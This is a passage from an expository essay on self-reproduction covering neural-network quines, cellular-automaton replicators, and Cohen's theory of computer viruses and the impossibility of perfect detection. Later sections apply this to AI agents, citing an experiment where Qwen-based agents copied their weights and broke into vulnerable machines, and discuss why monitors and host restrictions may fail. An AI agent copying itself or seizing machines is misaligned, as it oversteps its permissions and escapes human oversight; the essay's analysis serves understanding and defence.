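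None of this proves that such a model is impossible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats an agent as saved weights plus the code that runs them. Together these form one finite string, so the agent is a program in Kleene's sense. But the theorem guarantees only that some program has the required behaviour. That program may not be a neural network of a given design, and even if it is, training may not find it. Norton's hand-designed network reproduces a stored network exactly, but it works from a separate description.

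Chang and Lipson tried to train a neural network to output its own weights. Because a network has fewer outputs than weights, they gave it the position of one weight at a time and trained it to output the value of that weight. Their main network had 20,100 weights. Its error was the sum of the squared differences between the real and predicted weights, so a perfect quine would score zero. The training target was unusual because every change to the weights also changed the right answers.

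The error was 90.16 before training, and ordinary training reduced it only to 32.10. The best method alternated ordinary training with a step that replaced every weight with the network's own prediction for it. This reduced the error to 0.86, or an average of about 0.0065 per weight. Without the ordinary training, the replacement step quickly drove all the weights towards zero. A network whose weights are all zero predicts them perfectly, so it is a trivial quine, like an empty file.

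Chang and Lipson also trained a slightly larger network to copy itself and recognise handwritten digits. It identified 90.41% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits. As training went on, the network got better at recognising digits but worse at predicting its own weights.

The first network is a quine only in a loose sense, even apart from its errors. It takes in the position of each weight through a fixed layer of random numbers, which it does not have to reproduce. With 20,100 positions and 100 units in the next layer, this fixed layer contains about two million numbers, roughly a hundred times as many as the weights the network does predict. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) raises the broader objection that such networks rely on outside machinery for both copying and training. Something else has to supply each position,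 collect the predicted weights and install them in a new network.

Small errors also matter more when the copies make copies. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) reports that neural quines lost their ability to do other tasks after some generations because of imperfect copying. Later researchers trained networks whose slightly wrong copies would still produce offspring close to the original, so the errors did not build up. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) calls a network an ε-fixpoint if it reproduces its weights to within a tolerance. This is reasonable for studying networks, but it is a weaker requirement than that for a quine, whose output has to match its source code character for character.

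### Copying the weight file instead

Zhang and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the model's lack of access to its weights. They argue that an AI system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can describe itself well enough to predict what its modifications will do. A bare model would have to describe its weights, and they expect any such description to be approximate, with errors that compound. An agent's harness is ordinary code, so Kleene's theorem applies to it directly. But an agent that rewrites only its harness leaves out the model, which provides most of its ability. They compare both the bare model and this kind of agent to von Neumann's machine without its blueprint.

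This fails as an argument about reproduction, because an agent can have ordinary software copy its weight file exactly, as the Qwen agents did in Air and colleagues' experiment. This is the file-reading method, except that the weights never pass through the model. Copying depends on the agent's access to the file, not on whether the model can see its weights while it runs.

Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on self-improvement and set aside physical self-replication as irrelevant to language models. Their argument is stronger for self-improvement, because copying a file doesn't reveal what any weight does. Even so, an agent with its own weight file has more options than they allow. They formally define introspection as a program simulating its own text for a limited number of steps. An agent could do something close to this by starting a second copy of itself and watching how it handles test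 tasks. The test would show how the copy behaves but not which weights to change. A training program can adjust the weights without anyone knowing what each one does, though this doesn't guarantee a better result.

### What the theorem leaves out

Kleene's theorem assumes a host that can run the program. The two-line quine prints itself only if a Python interpreter runs it, and it would be an error in most other languages. Zhang and colleagues describe von Neumann's machine as a direct consequence of the theorem, because if f(x) is a program that builds the machine described by x, the fixed point will build itself. But such an f exists only in a world with suitable parts and some means of assembling them, and von Neumann had to design that world separately.

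The theorem also doesn't cover resources, because computability places no limit on time or storage. Fenner gives a program that calculates factorials by repeatedly running its own text, and describes it as inefficient. An agent that copies itself to a new machine needs enough storage there for its weights and enough processing power to run them. At two bytes each, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes.

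The theorem holds for every computable f, and printing the program's own text is only one of infinitely many choices. A program that can obtain its own text therefore also need not copy itself. The three-line program above rebuilds its entire text in memory, prints only the number 63, and stops.

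## Telling self-reproduction from being copied

Burks used a simple example to show how easily a claim of self-reproduction becomes trivial. Every cell in a grid holds 0 or 1, and a cell becomes 1 as soon as any of its neighbours is 1, so a single 1 spreads to its neighbours and then to theirs. If any area of the grid counts as a machine, even one cell, then the first 1 has reproduced itself. Crystals spread through a solution in a similar way, and a page multiplies when someone photocopies it.

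Asking for a more intricate object doesn't solve the problem, because some rules copy everything. One of them is the classroom hat rule from earlier, which makes a cell 1 if exactly one of the two cells beside it was 1. Here it copies the pattern 1101 in four steps:

```
000011010000
000111001000
001101110100
011101010010
110100001101
```

The rule also copies longer patterns, though this takes more steps. It is a one-dimensional form of the parity rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the cells it depends on are 1. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, describes a two-dimensional form in which a single 1 soon becomes five separate 1s. He attributes this reproduction to the "physics" of the grid, not to the cell itself.

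### Requiring a universal machine

Burks's solution was to require some minimum complexity. He required a self-reproducing machine to also be a Turing machine, which von Neumann's design can be if it includes a universal computer. Others required universal construction instead. Both requirements exclude a single 1, because it can neither compute nor build anything.

Langton objected that requiring universal construction excludes too much. Nobody has shown that any living thing is a universal constructor, and the first self-replicating molecules almost certainly were not.

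The requirement also excludes too little. In 1973 Gabor Herman described a machine that could compute and construct universally but whose reproduction was still trivial. He concluded that the theory needed new conditions. Requiring universality doesn't ensure that the machine does the copying itself. Suppose a photocopier for solid objects copied a laptop. Apart from its limited memory, the laptop is a universal computer, but its computing would play no part in the copying.

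*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) presents a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation but cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication.

### Langton's loop

Langton proposed that an object reproduces itself only if it actively directs the construction of its copy and is primarily, though not totally, responsible for that construction. As a test, he required the object to use its stored information in both of the ways von Neumann described, interpreting it as instructions and copying it as data. He then built a small pattern that passes this test without being a universal constructor.

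The pattern is a square loop on a grid where each cell can be in one of eight states. The loop is a channel of cells in state 1 between walls of cells in state 2. A signal is a pair of cells, such as a 7 followed by a 0, that moves along the channel one cell per step. At one corner the channel branches into an arm. Every signal splits in two there, and one copy continues round the loop while the other travels down the arm. The circulating signals are the loop's description, so it has no separate tape.

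The description consists of six 7s and two 4s. Each 7 lengthens the arm by one cell, and the two 4s together turn it left. The signals build one side and one corner each time they go round, and because all four sides of the square are alike, four rounds build the whole loop.

The arm then runs into its own side and joins it. Signals collide there and produce two new ones. One, a 5, travels back towards the parent, removes the connection between the loops, and starts a new arm at the parent's next corner. The other, a 6, enters the offspring and starts an arm there. After 151 steps the grid contains an exact copy of the original loop, and the parent is about to build another.

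The first loop can reproduce four times, once on each side, but its immediate offspring have room to reproduce only twice. If a loop's next site is occupied, the loop pulls in its arm and blocks its own channel, and its signals disappear one by one as they reach the block. The colony therefore grows with active loops at its edge and empty ones in the middle, and Langton compares it to a coral reef.

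The loop passes Langton's test because the branch copies the signals and the tip of the arm interprets them. The 1101 pattern fails because nothing in it acts as an instruction.

But the loop also gets a lot of help from its grid. Langton adapted it from a larger machine by Edgar Codd, which needed six cells of signals to lengthen an arm by one cell. A loop could not hold enough signals of that kind to build another loop of its own size, so Langton changed the grid's rules until three cells were enough. This moved some of the work from the object to the rules. He allowed for such help, but the word "primarily" does not specify how much is too much. John Byl's 1989 loop has only 12 cells, compared with 86 in Langton's, and Wikipedia's *Byl's loop* counts four or five of those 12 as instructions. In an object this small, it is hard to tell whether a cell is an instruction or merely triggers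 the rules.

Langton's test also excludes at least one machine that does its own copying. Laing's machine makes a description of itself by inspecting its own body. It interprets this description but then destroys it instead of copying it for the offspring.

### Comparing outcomes with and without a parent

*A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (Adams and Lipson, 2009) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score. It compares two worlds that are as alike as possible, except that one starts with the object and the other without it. The score is

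R = lim log( ∫₀ᵗ P₁(s) ds / ∫₀ᵗ P₀(s) ds ) as t → ∞

where P₁(s) is the object's presence at time s in the world that started with it, and P₀(s) is its presence in the other world. Presence means the probability that a randomly chosen part of the world matches the object closely enough. A score of zero means that the object makes no difference to its future numbers, and a negative score means that it reduces them.

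This works well for crystals, which seem to fall between clear cases. Suppose that crystals grow exponentially and that a seed has a 0.1% chance of forming by itself in each unit of time. Adding a seed at the start then scores about 6.9, meaning about a thousand times as much crystal over the long run. If the chance is 99.9%, the score is only 0.13, because a seed would almost certainly have formed anyway.

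The score can also be infinite. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose designed mechanical blocks that join into copies of a starting pair when shaken, but never form a first pair by themselves. Without a starting pair there are no copies, so the ratio's denominator is zero. When Adams and Lipson modelled blocks with a 1% chance of joining by accident in each collision, the score fell to between 0 and log 2, depending on where the starting pair stood in the row.

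They deliberately ignore whether the object or its environment does the copying because, they say, every pattern in a cellular automaton, however elaborate, depends on the rules to copy it. They recognise that anything might then count as a self-replicator if it were put into a factory that duplicates whatever it is given, but they hope that trivial cases will get low scores.

The opening examples suggest that the score does not distinguish objects that reproduce themselves from objects that are copied. A grid of 0s never produces a 1 under Burks's rule, so a single 1 gets an infinite score, just as Penrose's blocks do. A page in a busy photocopier also scores extremely high, since the same text would almost never appear by chance. The score measures how much an object's presence affects how many copies exist later, which is useful for comparing replicators.

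### Doubrovinski's definition

In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) proposes changing parts of the object and observing the offspring to find out what does the copying. At his request, Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, proposed and wrote the definition and the proofs about self-reproduction.

The definition measures information by Kolmogorov complexity. K(x | y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. If this length is small, y almost determines x. The program is always given the grid's rule as well, so the definition does not attribute information supplied by the rule to the object.

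An object is a pattern in a box with blank cells around it. To apply the definition, one divides the object's cells into a code and a machine and chooses two allowances in bits, k and c. The object reproduces itself if it meets five conditions, which Doubrovinski groups into four.

1. **The object proliferates.** For any number N, there is a time when the grid contains N separate descendants. A descendant is a box of the same shape, also with blank cells around it. The parent determines its contents to within k bits, the surroundings alone do not account for them, and they determine the parent to within k bits.
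2. **Offspring inherit changes to the code.** For at least half of all possible replacements of the code, the contents of the offspring's box determine the replacement to within k bits.
3. **Offspring do not inherit changes to the machine.** For at least half of all possible replacements of the machine, the offspring's box contains at most k bits of information about the replacement.
4. **The code determines the machine.** K(machine | rule, box, code) is at most c, which leaves room for a decoding procedure.
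5. **Removing the machine stops the copying.** If someone blanks the machine's cells, the number of copies of the remaining code never exceeds some fixed limit.

Doubrovinski proves that nothing reproduces itself in Burks's grid of spreading 1s. Every new 1 touches an old one, so patches of 1s can merge, but no new separate patch ever appears.

Under the two-dimensional parity rule, every pattern proliferates. But if someone blanks part of a pattern, the rule copies whatever is left. He proves that no choice of code and machine avoids this if k is above a small constant.

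The condition on the machine is weaker than it looks, because a machine that copied its own body directly could meet it just by being fragile. Most random replacements would wreck a complicated machine, so no offspring would form. Doubrovinski counts such damage as not inherited, because an empty box contains no information about the damage.

### Why observation is not enough

Doubrovinski also proves that nobody can tell whether a machine is built from its code just by watching it reproduce. His proof uses objects that consist of a tape and a machine, both strings of 0s and 1s. For example, an object might have the tape 1011 and the machine 10. Under a "build" rule, it has two offspring with the same tape, and their machines come from the tape's first two digits, 10. Under a "copy" rule, both offspring get the parent's tape and machine. The two rules produce the same offspring in this case.

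| Parent's tape and machine | Offspring under "build" | Offspring under "copy" |
|---|---|---|
| 1011, 10 | 1011, 10 | 1011, 10 |
| 1011, 11 | 1011, 10 | 1011, 11 |

If the first parent has the machine 10, both rules produce the same family tree forever, so no calculation from that tree can distinguish them. But if someone changes the first machine to 11, the next generation shows which rule produced it.

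Langton's test has this problem too. Even if every generation has a description and a matching machine, an observer can't tell whether the machine came from the description.

Interventions alone are not enough either. Suppose that a rule copies an object only if the object's machine is one particular string of 100 binary digits. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible machines would reproduce, and it would look remarkably well designed even though the rule already contains the string and merely checks for it. Doubrovinski shows that one cannot detect this by counting offspring or working machines, so he measures information relative to the rule.

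### Three test cases

The definition covers only patterns in cellular automata, but its conditions are easy to apply to a photocopied page. If the top half of the page is the code and the bottom half is the machine, changes to the top half appear in the copies, as they should, but so do changes to the bottom half, which should not. The photocopier also still copies the top half when the bottom half is blank. The page therefore fails the conditions, and dividing it any other way fails for the same reasons.

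Even if the page and the photocopier are treated together as one object, that object does not proliferate. The page would be the code and the photocopier the machine, and removing the machine would stop the copying. But the offspring are only pages, and nobody could work out the photocopier's design from them, so they are not descendants of the whole object.

Given a tape that describes A, von Neumann's constructor A builds another A, but without a tape. Doubrovinski argues that this offspring is not a descendant because it contains no code. However, a short program could examine the new machine cell by cell and write out the tape that describes it. If k is large enough to allow for that program, the offspring does determine the parent. A constructor that kept rereading its tape could then have any number of descendants, none of which could reproduce.

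The definition never requires descendants to be able to reproduce. Adding this requirement would exclude the constructor.

The definition is meant to include von Neumann's full machine. Doubrovinski proves that any object that makes exact copies of itself in an otherwise empty grid qualifies if its copies multiply without limit, changes to its code and machine have the right effects, and its code does not multiply alone. He conjectures, but does not prove, that some complete version of von Neumann's machine meets these conditions.

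He expects unlimited multiplication to be the hardest to prove, because the machines must never build into one another and a simulation can check only finitely many generations. The proof also requires choosing an exact design, because von Neumann did not specify his machine down to the last cell and Pesavento's working version adds states to the grid. Doubrovinski expects it will be easy to show that a tape does not multiply alone, since nothing in it moves until a machine reads it.

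Inheritance may be a bigger obstacle than he suggests. The definition covers every possible replacement of the code, and each cell can take any of the grid's states. Von Neumann's grid has 29 states, but his tape uses only two. Burks notes that the machine reads a tape cell by telling those two apart and cannot detect every state. Most replacements would therefore leave a tape that the machine could not copy faithfully. Restricting the definition to readable tapes would avoid this difficulty.

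Even with that change, Langton's loop would probably fail to meet the definition. If its signals change at random, its arm is unlikely to close into a loop and produce offspring that inherit the change. A program that checked its own text for errors and refused to copy an altered version would fail for a similar reason. Both direct their own copying but lack heritable variation. Reproduction does not require such variation, so the definition seems too strict on this point.

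### How much of the work the object does

The definition may also admit objects that do very little. Doubrovinski's example is a rule that copies any code next to a special "catalyst" cell and puts a new catalyst beside every copy. An object made of some code and one catalyst could meet all the conditions. Removing the catalyst stops the copying, even though the rule does nearly all of it.

He therefore also measures how much the object contributes. This measure is the complexity, given the rule, of the simplest machine that could replace the object's own and still make the original object proliferate. For the catalyst, the measure is tiny because one cell is enough.

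The difficulty is that a short program might find a working machine by trying one candidate after another. If so, even von Neumann's machine would get a low score, although its full design is much longer than that program.

Doubrovinski instead proposes measuring the length of the shortest proof, in a fixed mathematical theory, that some machine would keep the object proliferating. A proof is needed because a search can show that a machine has made a thousand copies, but not that it will never stop. This length depends on the theory, since a stronger one may allow much shorter proofs. For a catalyst, a brief argument about one generation and the next should be enough. For von Neumann's machine, the proof would have to show that the constructor and copier work correctly. Doubrovinski expects this proof to be much longer, but he has not proved this.

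## Cohen's definition of a computer virus and the limits of detection

Doubrovinski's definition is meant to determine how much of the copying an object does for itself. Theorists of computer viruses instead studied whether running a program leads to more copies, and whether anyone can tell in advance. Fred Cohen began this work in 1983 as a graduate student at the University of Southern California.

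### The informal definition and the first experiments

In 1984 Cohen defined a computer virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". Each infected program may also act as a virus. Because the copy may have evolved, a virus, unlike a quine, does not have to reproduce its text exactly.

A program can meet Cohen's definition of a virus without doing harm. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen 1987), the journal version of the 1984 paper, describes a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space, and attaches itself so that the program unpacks when run. It counts as a virus because it infects programs, whereas a worm, which travels between computers without changing other programs, is not a virus however much damage it does.

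Cohen wrote his first virus in eight hours for a computer running Unix. With the administrators' permission, he placed it in a new graphics program and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. The virus did no damage, and he carried out every infection by hand to keep the virus under control. In each of five attacks, he gained full rights over the system within an hour, and the fastest took less than five minutes. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

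In July 1984, Cohen tested a prototype on a computer with a military-style security policy, which stopped secret information from flowing down to less trusted users. The virus spread from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting a flaw, because the policy allowed information, including programs, to flow upwards. Under such a policy, a virus can spread further if a less trusted user writes it.

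The tests were small, and the second ran on a computer reserved for the experiment, so they show that viruses could work but not how fast they would spread elsewhere. When Cohen later measured sharing on Unix systems, he found that it varied greatly between systems and that a few users accounted for most of it. He suggested that protecting those users would slow a virus considerably.

### Viral sets

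The informal definition depends on the words "program", "infect" and "evolved" without defining them. Cohen's later formal definition, which Spinellis restates in a paper on virus detection, refers only to symbols on the tape of a Turing machine.

Let M be a Turing machine whose tape has a first square and continues forever in one direction. Let V be a non-empty set of finite sequences of tape symbols. The pair (M, V) is a viral set if:

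```
for all v ∈ V, all histories h, all times t, all squares j:

   if    S(t) = S(0)
   and   P(t) = j
   and   the tape at time t holds v, starting at square j

   then there exist v′ ∈ V, a square j′, and times t″ and t′ where

         t < t″ < t′
         the tape at time t′ holds v′, starting at square j′
         the squares of v′ do not overlap those of v
         P(t″) is one of the squares of v′
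```

A history is a complete run of M from some starting tape. S(t) is the machine's state at time t in that run, and P(t) is the position of its head.

Each quantifier adds a requirement or allows some freedom:

- **For all v in V.** Every member of the set has to lead to another member, so the set contains no sterile sequences.
- **For all histories.** This has to happen whatever else is on the tape.
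- **For all t and j.** It has to happen whenever and wherever M is in its starting state with its head on the first symbol of v. This is how the definition represents M beginning to interpret v as a program.
- **There exists v′ in V.** The new sequence can be any member of the set, including v itself. This is where the definition allows a virus to evolve.
- **There exist j′ and t′.** The new sequence can appear anywhere outside v, after any length of time.
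- **There exists t″.** M's head must visit at least one square of the new sequence in the meantime, so a sequence that M never touched does not count.

A viral set is a set of sequences, each of which makes the machine write another member of the set elsewhere on its tape.

Here is a toy machine whose tape can hold the symbols A, B and 0. Cohen's machines can move the head left or right, or leave it where it is.

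| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A | Right | Write B |
| Start | B | B | Right | Write A |
| Start | 0 | 0 | None | Stop |
| Write B | Any | B | None | Stop |
| Write A | Any | A | None | Stop |
| Stop | Any | The same symbol | None | Stop |

Suppose M starts at time 0 with its head on square 5, which holds an A. At time 1 the head is on square 6, and by time 2 that square holds a B. This satisfies the definition for A, with v′ = B, j′ = 6, t″ = 1 and t′ = 2. If M starts on a B instead, it writes an A in the next square, so (M, {A, B}) is a viral set.

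Neither A nor B forms a viral set by itself. If the tape holds one A and 0s everywhere else, M writes a B and stops, so no second A appears. But A is still a virus for M, because a virus is any member of a viral set.

The toy machine stops after making one copy. To get another, someone has to start M again on the new symbol, just as someone has to run a quine's output. The formal definition does not require the machine ever to run the copy.

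### Which sequences are viruses?

If a sequence v makes M write another copy of v, then {v} is a viral set by definition, because v′ must be a member of the set and v is the only one.

For a given machine M, the union of any viral sets is also a viral set. Each v in the union comes from one of the original sets, where it produces some v′ in that same set. Since v′ is also in the union, v still meets the definition. The union of all viral sets for M is therefore the largest one, and it contains every virus for that machine. Two viruses can thus belong to the same viral set without being related.

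The sequences that two viral sets have in common do not always form a viral set. Suppose a machine writes B and C when it starts on A, and writes A when it starts on either B or C. Then {A, B} and {A, C} are both viral sets. Their only common member is A, and {A} is not viral because the machine never writes another A when it starts on A.

Any finite sequence is a virus for some machine. For example, the word HELLO is a virus for a machine that moves five squares to the right and writes HELLO, regardless of what it has read. When this machine starts on HELLO, it produces a second HELLO. The same method works for any other finite sequence, as long as the machine has enough states to write it.

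Spinellis also lists Cohen's results that some machines have no viruses and that on others every sequence is a virus. A machine that stops immediately has no viruses because its head never leaves the first square. Every sequence is a virus on a machine that always stays in its starting state and moves right without changing any symbol. To see this, let V contain every finite sequence. After the head passes any sequence v in V, it visits another square, and the symbol there is a one-symbol sequence that also belongs to V. This meets the formal conditions, although nothing on the tape has changed.

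Whether a file is a virus therefore depends on what interprets it. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) gives the example of text files containing special sequences that some editors carry out as commands. Such a file could spread a virus through one of those editors, but not through a program that only displays its text.

The HELLO machine also shows that Cohen's formal definition does not depend on what does the copying. The machine's rules contain the word HELLO, and the copy on the tape contributes nothing to the copying. Cohen's viruses are therefore replicators, but they need not reproduce themselves. Doubrovinski's definition avoids this problem by measuring information relative to the rule, which already contains HELLO.

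van Zelst (2008), in *Turing machines and computer viruses*, argues that standard Turing machines are the wrong model altogether. Infection involves at least two programs, a virus and its victim, whereas a standard machine interprets only one. The formal definition indeed has no victim, since v′ can appear on squares that previously held only 0s. It captures copying but leaves out the infection that Cohen had called the key property of a virus. The best-known result about viruses does not depend on this choice of model, because its proof also works for ordinary programs.

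### Why no detector can be perfect

Suppose that someone has written a perfect virus detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes, and answers "yes" if the program is a virus and "no" if it is not. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, shows that D cannot exist by describing a program that consults it and does the opposite. Call this program C. It does the following:

1. Obtain its own text.
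2. Run D on that text.
3. If D answers "no", infect another program. If D answers "yes", infect nothing.

If D answers "yes", C infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "no", C infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can carry out step 1.

The proof relies on D always finishing. If D ran forever on C, C would wait forever and infect nothing, so D would have failed to clear a harmless program.

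Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives a different proof that does not need a program designed to contradict the detector. It starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Turing's work showed that no algorithm can do this for every program.

Any program P can be turned into a new program that runs P, redirects everything P writes to temporary copies of files, and infects another program once P has stopped. The new program is a virus exactly when P stops, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. Without the redirection, P might infect a file and then run forever, in which case the detector would correctly answer "yes" even though P never stops.

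A similar argument applies to viral sets. Let M be a machine that simulates P and copies v only after P stops. Deciding whether (M, {v}) is a viral set then means deciding whether P stops.

Cohen also proved that no algorithm can always determine whether two evolved versions of a virus are equivalent. Suppose two versions each run a detector that checks whether they are equivalent. If it returns yes, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so the detector is wrong. If it returns no, neither prints anything and they behave identically, so the detector is wrong again.

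### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that always finishes and gives the right answer for every program. Cohen points out that one can still write a detector for any particular virus, and a virus that evades any particular detector. His example detector looks for a number that one of his viruses places at the start of every infected file, so changing the number evades it.

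A detector can also avoid one kind of error completely. If it flags every program, it never misses a virus, and if it flags none, it never raises a false alarm. Both extremes are useless, but many detectors between them are useful. Evans notes that a detector can be right nearly all the time without contradicting the theorem, and that companies selling virus scanners balance missed viruses against annoying false alarms.

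The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program that runs without outside input must eventually stop or repeat a state. In principle, one could therefore decide what it will do by simulating it for long enough, but the number of states makes this impractical. Evans gives the example of a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, for which that number has more than 39,000 digits.

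Cohen argued that watching programs run does not solve the problem either. A virus may act only on certain inputs, and predicting when it will act requires recognising those inputs, which is as hard as recognising a virus from its text. His argument holds for prediction, but a monitor can block a program's attempt to change another program without having predicted it. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such monitors could not be perfect. The difficulty is specifying the forbidden behaviour precisely enough to stop every malicious program without stopping useful ones.

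### A virus that every detector gets wrong

Cohen's program C defeats only D, the detector it consults. Another detector could classify C correctly by working out D's answer and reversing it. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White described a single virus that no detector can identify perfectly. *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a post on Juan Tapiador's blog 3OHA, explains how the virus works.

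Chess and White use "viral set" in their own sense, to mean a maximal set of programs in which every program eventually produces every other. Each version of their virus, W, has a replaceable part that returns true or false for any text it receives. When a version runs, it applies this part to its own full text. If the result is true, it stops without spreading. Otherwise, it spreads, and its offspring receive a random program as their replaceable part.

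Every detector for W is wrong about at least one program. Let s be a program with the structure of W and the detector as its replaceable part. If the detector identifies s as a version of W, s stops without spreading, so it is not a virus. If the detector does not, s spreads, and it is a version that W can produce because a random replacement can be any program.

A detector can still catch every version of W by flagging any program with W's structure and ignoring the replaceable part, but it will also raise false alarms about programs like s that never spread. Chess and White draw the practical lesson that having a copy of a virus does not always make it possible to build a detector with no false alarms. These false alarms would do little harm, though, because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a program that consists of a virus and something that happens to stop it.

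### Known viruses that mutate

Most virus scanners look for known viruses. This is easy if a virus always contains the same text. Spinellis cites a method that finds a fixed pattern of length M in a program of length N in at most N + M steps. A virus that rewrites itself in each generation is harder to identify. Spinellis proved that doing so reliably is NP-complete, even if the virus's length is bounded.

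Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can find them quickly in every case. A standard example is satisfiability. Given a formula of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", the problem is to decide whether any choice of values makes it true.

Spinellis turns each formula into a virus with three parts: the code that produces the next generation, a true-or-false flag, and a counter. The flag starts as false and the counter at 0. Each generation reads the binary digits of the counter as values for the variables and tests the formula. If the formula is true for those values, the next generation's flag becomes true and stays true. The counter goes up by one each generation until it has covered every combination of values.

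Take the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", which has four combinations:

| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | False | False |
| 1 | True | False | False | False |
| 2 | False | True | True | True |
| 3 | True | True | False | True |

After four generations, the counter is 4 and the flag is true. Suppose a detector receives the original virus and a second program with the same code, a counter of 4 and a true flag, and must decide whether the second program is a descendant of the first. The answer is yes only if some combination of values makes the formula true, so a fast and reliable detector would also solve satisfiability quickly. With N variables there are 2ᴺ combinations, so running the virus to find out takes too long unless N is small.

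This proof shows that detection is at least as hard as satisfiability. To be NP-complete, a problem must also have "yes" answers that are quick to check. Detection meets this requirement for candidates of this kind, because anyone given the right values can put them into the formula and confirm that it is true.

The result applies to detectors that are never wrong, and Spinellis explains that accepting some errors avoids the difficulty. A scanner can report any program that contains the virus's code, whatever the values of the virus's flag and counter, in time proportional to the program's length. It would sometimes report a combination of values that the virus could never produce, but users would probably tolerate that.

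A virus scanner will raise more false alarms if a mutating virus leaves only a short string of bytes unchanged for it to search for. Spinellis notes that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so each would appear about four times in 18 gigabytes of random data. A scanner searching for one of them would flag almost every such disk.

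### Compilers as viruses

Cohen accepted that his definition includes some ordinary software. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself, for example, meets the definition because it changes another program to include an evolved copy of itself. Cohen called this a "legitimate virus" and added that, since most compilers can do it, every use of a compiler is a potential viral attack. Thompson's altered compiler shows that such an attack is possible.

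Spafford considered the definition too broad, complaining that it classes compilers, editors and even standard file-transfer programs as viruses. The definition had also caused confusion when Cohen and others wrote about "good viruses", a phrase that most people in the field regarded as an oxymoron. According to Spafford, no formal definition of a virus had gained wide acceptance by 1994.

Spafford aimed this complaint at the formal definition, but it fits the informal one better. An editor can copy itself if a user opens its file and saves it under another name. But under the formal definition, a member of a viral set has to produce another member whatever else is on the tape, so an editor qualifies only if the sequence v includes the commands to make the copy. Similarly, a compiler qualifies only together with its own source code and an instruction to compile it.

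The same requirement excludes some programs that almost everyone would call viruses. Suppose a virus spreads only if it finds a program it has not already infected. On a tape without such a program it produces nothing, so it fails the formal definition, which requires each member of V always to lead to another. It still meets the informal definition, which requires only that a virus *can* infect other programs.

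Spafford preferred John Inglis's definition, under which a virus must have an at least partly automated ability to reproduce and must spread by attaching itself to other things that move between systems. This excludes a file-transfer program that only carries out a user's commands. But "partly automated" is as vague as Langton's "primarily responsible", and a compiler that includes itself in its output could still qualify as a virus.

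A definition based only on copying cannot separate legitimate viruses from harmful ones, because both may copy themselves in the same way. The difference often depends on what the user wanted. Evans makes a similar point about a program that replaces advertisements on web pages, which could be malware or an ad blocker that the user installed on purpose.

### Detecting agents that copy themselves

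Evans's proof works for almost any behaviour, not just infection. If the final step copies an agent's weights and harness to another computer instead of infecting a file, a perfect detector would again solve the halting problem. Therefore, no algorithm can examine the files of every possible agent and correctly decide whether the agent will copy itself.

Despite the proof, people can still test a particular agent by running it in a closed environment for as long as they intend to use it and observing what it does. The main difficulty is that the test covers only some of the situations the agent might meet. A language model also usually picks its output partly at random, so an agent may copy itself in one run and not in the next. Dealing with this requires a definition of viral sets for probabilistic machines.

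Cohen's point about hosts also applies to a model's weight file, which is not a replicating agent by itself. In Air and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen model spread because its harness could run commands and other machines were vulnerable. The same weights could not spread through a harness that only displayed text to a user, so a detector that examined only the weights would lack much of the information it needed.

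Copies of the Qwen model may be easier to detect than early viruses because they are so much larger. Some of Cohen's viruses took up less than 100 bytes, whereas the model's weights take up tens of gigabytes, and a transfer of that size is harder to hide. Defenders can also recognise an exact copy by its checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, but changing even one weight will normally change the checksum.

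A match also would not show who made the copy. Many people install Qwen models for ordinary reasons, and an engineer's installation script may issue the same commands as an agent. The compiler poses the same problem, and solving it requires records of which program or person started each copy. Cohen was surprised that none of the systems he examined recorded who owned a program when another user ran it, because he thought detectors would need this information to catch even the simplest viruses.

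One of Cohen's proposed defences has become weaker. To defeat the hidden code in Thompson's compiler, he suggested rewriting the login program and the compiler so thoroughly that the code would no longer recognise them. He assumed that even the "best AI program of the day" could not recognise them in the time available. This defence works against fixed code that looks for particular text, but it is much less promising against an agent whose language model can read unfamiliar programs and work out what they do.

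Restrictions on the host avoid the detection problem because nobody has to predict what a program will do. Cohen identified three conditions that together allow a virus to spread throughout a system: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and the system can interpret that information as a program. A system can limit the spread by removing any one of these conditions. Complete isolation prevents sharing. A system can also count how many times users have passed on a piece of information and make it unusable above some limit. A mail system that can only display messages cannot run anything in them.

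Each restriction has an equivalent for agents. Developers can cut off an agent's network access, prevent it from starting programs on other machines, or limit it to a few tools that cannot run arbitrary code. Cohen found that such restrictions made ordinary computers less useful, and the same is true of agents. A coding agent, for example, has to run the code it writes, which the last restriction would prevent.

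Limits on passing programs from one user to another also depend on the host enforcing them. Cohen avoided exploiting software flaws in his experiments, and his viruses spread using only the permissions that users already had. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiment, however, broke into other machines. Such a limit would not stop an agent that had taken control of the machine enforcing it.

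## Viruses defined as fixed points of computable functions

Cohen's formal definition describes symbols on the tape of one Turing machine and does not mention infected programs. In *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses*, Adleman (1988) instead defined a virus as a computable function A that turns every program p into its infected form, A(p). This definition does not depend on any particular kind of machine, because it refers only to what each program does with its input.

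### Injure, infect or imitate

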